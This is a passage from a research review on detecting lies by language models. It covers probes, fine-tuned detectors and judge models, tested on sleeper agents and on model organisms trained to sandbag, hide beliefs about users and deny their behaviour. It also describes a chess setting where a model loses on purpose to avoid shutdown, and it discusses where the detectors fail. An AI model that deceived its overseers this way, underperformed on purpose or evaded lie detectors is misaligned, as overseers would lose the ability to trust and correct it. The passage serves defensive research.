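The last column shows that the activations separate lies from honest responses within each set, though the probe could be detecting a confounder, such as whether a response denies something.

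Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model without the usual refusals to check Llama's responses in the set of wrong answers under harm pressure. Its classifications differed from the labels for 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest responses. If all of these were labelling errors, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, because it would give high scores to 66% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest responses. Similar errors may explain why the probe trained on the same set had an AUROC of only 0.82 on Mistral. Errors at these rates can't explain AUROCs far below 0.5, because they only move a detector's AUROC towards 0.5.

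The kind of lie in the training data also mattered. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, a mixture of all three, and the benchmark's standard training data alone. At two thirds of the model's depth, fabrications worked best for lies the model told about itself, omissions for both harm-pressure sets, and the standard data for the secret about gender. Omissions plausibly help with denials of knowledge because both withhold something. The mixture was never the best on any test set at either depth. The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the exact order may not be reliable.

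### Do more realistic training lies help?

Most lies used to train probes are artificial because someone asked for them, and often also because the model didn't write them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied the effect of instructing a model to deceive, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each scenario stated a fact in the system prompt, then asked a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the prompt only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged which responses were deceptive.

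| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than probes trained on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, or that its noisier labels made the probe rely less on features specific to the setting. A simpler explanation is that no instruction separates the two classes in the spontaneous data, so the probe can't learn to detect an instruction.

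The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. Two directions would have a cosine of 0.5 if each were the sum of a shared part and a separate part of equal length, with all three parts at right angles to each other. But the shared part may not represent deception. It could, for instance, represent contradicting a fact in the prompt, which fabricated answers do in both settings.

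Transfer was much worse on a more detailed task. Luikham trained a probe on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous responses, the probe correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. The instructed and spontaneous settings were unusually similar, because the same language model wrote all the scenarios in the same format.

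In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on a much wider range of lies, all written by the models. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, the model plays a publicist and denies a client's conviction. In another, it plays chess and loses on purpose because the prompt says it will be shut down if its rating gets too high. They counted a response as a lie only if it contradicted the model's answer to a neutral prompt, then used GPT-5 to check the labels.

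Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Unlike training a probe, fine-tuning changed how the model itself processes the text. They trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types, AUROC reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Combining datasets didn't improve transfer. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the poor transfer.

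Transfer depended more on how similar the lies were on the surface than on how the researchers categorized them. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked well on chess sandbagging, which also involves claiming an inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. The detectors seem to have learned surface features of the lies in each setting, such as agreement with the user or denial of an ability.

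Some of the examples may not have been lies. The GPT-5 check changed about a quarter of the labels. In one setting, a star next to a wrong answer led the model to choose it, and the model then gave a different reason for its choice. The model may have had no access to the real reason. If so, its explanation was mistaken but not dishonest, and a detector can't learn to recognize deception from examples like it.

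These results suggest that limited capacity isn't the main reason probes transfer poorly. A fine-tuned language model can compute far more complex functions than a linear probe, yet it still learned features specific to the training settings, even when the lies were in the model's own words. But the results don't show that a probe trained on the same data would fail similarly, because fine-tuning a model to answer a question may favour different features. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on internal representations may do better.

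### How do probes compare with reading the text?

Hopkins and colleagues also found that a large model, Qwen3-235B, could detect its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 when asked about them. A contest in July 2026 compared text-based detectors with probes more directly. Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric asked 19 teams to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to lie. In one track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and query a small trusted model. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations.

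The research group EleutherAI, which led both tracks for most of the month, published the results of the organizers' baseline detectors on the two validation sets. These are mean AUROCs across three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Small trusted model judging the text | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Probe averaged over the response | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Probe after a follow-up question | 0.74 | 0.52 |

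The averages combine very different results. On Iris, the first of the two probes had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen models and 0.475 on Nemotron.

EleutherAI's own text-based detector had the trusted model answer the question itself, break the suspect model's reply into claims and judge them. Its mean AUROC across both sets was 0.926, which rose to 0.945 when the team added information from inside the suspect model. Most of this information came from showing the suspect model its own conversation, asking whether the reply was honest, and measuring how much more likely it was to answer "no" than "yes". The team used a linear probe only when a conversation included tool use and the trusted model found no factual claims to check.

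The team limited the probe's role because probes had been unreliable. It had tried more than ten variants, and they often did well on the development data but fell towards chance, or below it, on the validation sets. After the contest, EleutherAI tested five linear probes on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets and significantly worse than chance on at least one.

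Text-based detectors also have a weakness that these datasets mostly hide, which is that a trusted model can often detect a lie because it knows the facts itself. EleutherAI showed this with 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The team gave every question the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." This is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others, but nothing in the reply shows which. Three judge models still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a judge model could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82.

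That strategy works because language models learn from much of the same text and so know many of the same things. It doesn't help with a model's private goals, or with facts that only the more capable suspect knows. The contest therefore shows that current probes are a poor choice for detecting lies about common knowledge, but it provides much less evidence about lies that involve private goals or knowledge, for which developers most need access to activations.

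### Is there a single direction to find?

Poor transfer could mean that models have no single direction for deception, only separate features for different kinds of lie. It could also mean that a general direction exists, but simple training data lead the probe to a different one. Natarajan and colleagues favour the first explanation and recommend probes matched to specific threats. Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist, and that training on one kind of lie often fails to find the general ones.

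Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. In these lies, the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all their datasets did well on each of them.

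The joint probe shows that one direction can classify all these datasets, but the datasets may not share a feature. Suppose each kind of lie has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and lies of one kind don't change activations along the other directions. The sum of these directions would then classify every kind correctly without a common signal. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be sums of specific ones, which would explain why steering along their general direction failed to make a model more truthful.

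Testing on a kind of lie that is absent from training would distinguish these possibilities. Let each kind have its own direction with salience *s*, and let all kinds also share one with salience *g*. A difference-of-means probe trained on *k* kinds puts weight *g* on the shared direction and *s*/*k* on each specific one. A lie of a familiar kind then scores *g*² + *s*²/*k*, and a lie of a new kind scores *g*². If the shared direction is a third as salient as each specific one, the new kind keeps this share of the familiar kind's margin:

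| Kinds of lie in training | Share of margin on a new kind |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 20 | 69% |

If different kinds of deception have no direction in common, a probe can't learn one, however many kinds the developer adds to the training data. So if transfer improves with more variety, that is evidence for a shared feature, though the feature could still be a confounder.

Training on varied datasets seems to help probes detect factual truth. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. For deception, however, combining datasets didn't help the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues, and mixing three types of lie didn't help the probes of Moustafa and colleagues. But neither study removed the confounders within each dataset,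 and a strong confounder can outweigh a shared deception direction.

The reversed rankings also suggest that confounders matter. If different kinds of lie had unrelated directions, a probe trained on one would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on another, not 0.12. The probe must have learned a confounder, as with the reversed sandbagging scores, but this doesn't prove that a general deception direction exists.

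The geometry of the directions is less informative than it might seem. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' directions explained only 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it explained 98%:

similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √((*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ)(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores correlate strongly with those of an accurate probe must also be fairly accurate, so the 98% doesn't explain why some probes agree and others don't. But it does show why ordinary cosines, including those that Luikham reports, predict transfer poorly.

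Some kinds of deception seem to share features. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception, the scores from six probes, including the ones for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The counterfeiting probe was in a group by itself. All 16 probes used the same facts and training method, which may have made them more alike.

A missed direction better explains why probes fail on false statements about facts that the model knows. Probes transfer well between many kinds of factual truth, and von Klinski and colleagues greatly improved detection of role-played falsehoods by removing a confounder from the training data, without adding any role-play. There is much less evidence for a direction that also covers sandbagging, sycophancy and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. In some of these cases, it isn't clear that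 the model believes something different from what it says.

Further training may also make a general direction less useful. Ying and colleagues compared three Llama models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In all three, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements transferred less well to sycophantic lies after this training. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

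## Do probes detect lying that was trained into a model?

Most of the lies in these tests came from a prompt or from pressure in the conversation. A model could also learn during training to pursue a goal and deny having it, and then the conversation might contain no sign of the lie. Researchers have no natural examples of this in a highly capable model, so they test detectors on models trained to behave this way, which are called model organisms.

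### The sleeper agents

In an early test of this kind, in 2024, Anthropic probed sleeper agents that it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Each probe was built from opposite answers to one question, as described earlier. For the question "Are you a helpful AI?", the researchers treated "no" as the dangerous answer. The probe from this pair had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.993 at separating prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that would not. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

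The probe separated nothing on a model without the backdoor, as it should. Other controls were less reassuring, because questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if they had an obvious true answer, with AUROCs up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953.

A random direction can do this well only if the two groups of prompts are very far apart. If the activations scatter over many dimensions, the gap between the groups' means must have been roughly three quarters of the typical distance from an activation to its own group's mean for the best of 1,000 random directions to score 0.953. With a gap a tenth as large, the best would have scored only about 0.57.

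The researchers confirmed that the difference was unusually salient. In some middle layers, the first principal component of the activations for coding questions separated the triggered questions from the rest. Changing the year barely moved the activations for questions unrelated to code along this component, so it represented more than the date.

Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might itself have created this salience. That is plausible because the training taught the model to switch between two behaviours on a single cue. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might have no such switch. The test also involved bad code rather than false statements, so it provides little evidence about lying.

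### A reflex, a changed belief or a lie?

It is also unclear whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone in the sense that matters most for safety. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a good detector of strategic deception might correctly leave it unflagged.

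A false statement can also be sincere. In a variant of the convincing game from Liars' Bench, Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. But when they had it play invented characters from another benchmark and then told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answers were not lies.

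These ambiguities affect how to interpret any test of a detector. If the labelled lies are reflexes or sincere mistakes, the labels are wrong and a detector is correct not to flag them. A detector can also pass such a test by recognizing the reflex, and then miss a deliberate lie.

Fine-tuning a known belief into a model doesn't remove the problem, because researchers still have to check that the training worked, which is harder if the model has learned to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play has probably learned a habit if it keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it. With a language model, researchers can vary the prompt and see whether the model adapts to what its listener seems to believe.

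### Models whose beliefs show in their reasoning

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of public model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three families, the creators had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. Many organisms were also based on Llama 3.3 70B, which reports unreliably on itself. Before any special training, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and training. When asked about four specific hidden behaviours it didn't have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

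The researchers therefore built their own organisms from those two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They tried seven hidden behaviours in each model. In one, the model silently assumes that the user is a woman, and in another, that the user is a man. In a third, it makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. In the other four, it invents citations about AI safety, praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, promotes itself, or steers users away from anything that harms animals. The organisms are meant to deny their behaviour when asked. The researchers excluded one of the 14 because it didn't lie consistently, which left 13.

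To make each organism, the researchers first described the behaviour and the denial in a system prompt. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and a second language model made small corrections. The researchers then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the transcripts, so that it behaved the same way without instructions.

The researchers checked in two ways that the model held the beliefs it denied. First, they kept a denial only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. In one example, the model writes that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. But the training transcripts contained reasoning of this kind, so the model could be writing it by reflex too.

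The second check used new tasks in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. For example, the French translation of "I was very pleased" depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the trained gender in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The score needn't be 100%, because a model can often answer sensibly without using the belief. An earlier organism from another team, trained to believe that the user is a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles. Cooney and colleagues describe this check only for the gender and maths organisms, so the evidence for the other four behaviours is weaker.

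### From prompted lies to trained lies

They tested four detectors:

- The contrast-pair probe is the design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that learns from instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The follow-up probe, described earlier, reads the activations at the answer to "Did you lie?". In its training data, the model names the country a famous city is in after an instruction to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Honest answers and denied lies both end in "no", so that word alone can't reveal the label.
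- The unrelated-questions classifier, a method also tested on Liars' Bench, uses the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions.
- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

They trained the first three separately on every model, including each organism, and set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed it.

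The test of prompted lies used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. It had about 5,000 answers, each given after one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, as described earlier for the contrast-pair probe, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across the 31 models. The trend was weakest for the follow-up probe, whose balanced accuracy was 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.73 on the more capable Kimi K2.6. The judge's trend may partly reflect which models write out their reasoning, since the judge can hardly tell a lie from a mistake without reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which normally doesn't write out its reasoning.

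Performance fell sharply on the trained organisms. These are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The follow-up probe's score may fall more than its medians suggest. The paper describes the prompted figures as results on the same base models, but its detailed results list 0.93 and 0.88 for this probe on the two Qwen models, not 0.81.

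### Why the two measures disagree

The contrast-pair probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely better than guessing, yet its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it usually scores lies above honest answers. The threshold accounts for much of the difference. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width that overlap enough to give an AUROC of 0.75:

| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
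|---|---|---|---|
| Best for balanced accuracy | 68% | 32% | 0.68 |
| Flags 1% of honest answers | 9% | 1% | 0.54 |

A result near 0.52 is therefore roughly what a strict threshold should produce from such a weak ranking. The follow-up probe has the same AUROC, but its balanced accuracy of 0.65 is close to the best any threshold could give in this example. For the unrelated-questions classifier, with an AUROC of 0.62, the best threshold would give only about 0.59.

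A looser threshold would raise the contrast-pair probe's balanced accuracy, but it would flag about a third of honest answers. Finding that threshold would also require labelled examples of trained lies.

### Fine-tuning or an unfamiliar kind of lie?

Unlike the model in the trivia test, the organisms were trained to lie, and they lie about their own behaviour or knowledge. To separate the effects of these two differences, Cooney and colleagues gave the original gender system prompts to Qwen 3.5 27B without fine-tuning it.

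The contrast-pair probe did badly even then, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, and the unrelated-questions classifier did about as badly. The unfamiliar kind of lie is therefore enough to explain why both failed. The follow-up probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so the researchers conclude that fine-tuning caused its later drop.

Removing the system prompt could explain the probe's lower score equally well as fine-tuning the weights. The prompt had told the model to deny knowing the user's gender, and every lie in the follow-up probe's training data came after an instruction to lie. If the probe partly tracks such instructions, it would work on the prompted model and get worse without the prompt. It also ranked role-played falsehoods backwards, as described earlier, which suggests that it tracks something other than lying. Restoring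 the prompt to the fine-tuned model would help separate the two explanations. If the score recovered, the missing instruction would be the likelier cause.

The effect may also be smaller than the overall medians suggest. In *Telling FIBS*, the follow-up probe's AUROC, read off a chart, is about 0.83 on the gender organisms and 0.74 on the others. Only the gender organisms have a prompted comparison, and the drop on them is less than 0.1.

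The judge held up best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that the test's design partly explains this score, because they kept a lie only if the written reasoning showed the contrary belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. The result shows that one language model can usually recognize beliefs that the filter had already found in the text, but not how the judge would do on a model that leaves its real belief out of its reasoning.

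### A larger probe on the same organisms

*Telling FIBS* reports much better results on the seven Qwen 3.6 organisms. Its main probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. The researchers trained it separately for each organism on the dataset described earlier. With the written reasoning left in the conversation, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the follow-up probe.

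The tests used different questions and honest examples, so the comparison is rough. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same dataset had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers tested. The best of these still scored about 0.09 below the larger probe. The remaining 0.11 of the gap could come from the training data or other differences between the studies.

In another test, the researchers removed the written reasoning, added an eighth organism, and compared lies about an organism's own goal with honest denials of goals it didn't have. The larger probe's median AUROC was 0.91, but at a false alarm rate of 2% it caught a median of only 40% of lies. A much simpler method did almost as well on these organisms. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much more likely it was to say "no" than "yes". This gave a median AUROC of 0.91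 and caught 39% of lies.

The eighth organism gives the same denial in two settings, one where it is false and one where it is true. When the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about graphics processors towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones, which is good evidence that it responds to more than the wording of the denial. However, the true denials still tended to score higher than other honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.745, while a probe that detected only lying should give about 0.5. Something else about questions on Bird Labs, perhaps the topic, must also raise the score.

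### When the label may be at fault

The larger probe did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 0.63. The researchers suspected that the organism doesn't always believe it underperforms. When they repeated the test after a maths question that the organism had answered wrongly on purpose, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They infer that the example made the organism believe it had the hidden goal, so its denial became a lie.

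The score could also have risen because the example put evidence against the denial into the conversation. The probe was trained mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so its score could have risen whatever the organism believed. A second method, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), had an AUROC of 0.80 on the original denials. The activations evidently held information that the probe didn't use, although the oracle had access to more layers and tokens.

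As on Liars' Bench, wrong labels could explain part of a low score. If half of the supposed lies were reflexes or sincere answers, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.75, the same as both earlier probes. It would also have a balanced accuracy of 0.75, because it would catch the other half with no false alarms. The contrast-pair probe's balanced accuracy was much lower, at 0.52, so wrong labels probably don't fully explain its result.

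Better labels are hard to get because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can only build tests from lies that some method already detects. One such method is reading the model's written reasoning, but Smith and colleagues object that this labels deception as honest whenever the reasoning doesn't mention it. A detector could then score well even if it only recognized deception that the model spells out.

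Smith and colleagues would rather study agents that act in complex environments, for example by gaming the measure of success in a coding task, because an action can contradict a statement more clearly than another statement can. They also want experiments that rule out role-play and more research on how a model's beliefs carry over from one context to another. Cooney and colleagues advise against using model organisms that may be acting on reflex, such as models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They recommend confirming a belief in several contexts, without wording that could suggest it to the model.

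To improve the detectors, they suggest training on many different model organisms and reading activations from more than one layer. They also propose contests in which one team trains models to evade a detector and another tries to catch those models. Their 13 model organisms were trained to deny their behaviour in words, but not to evade probes.
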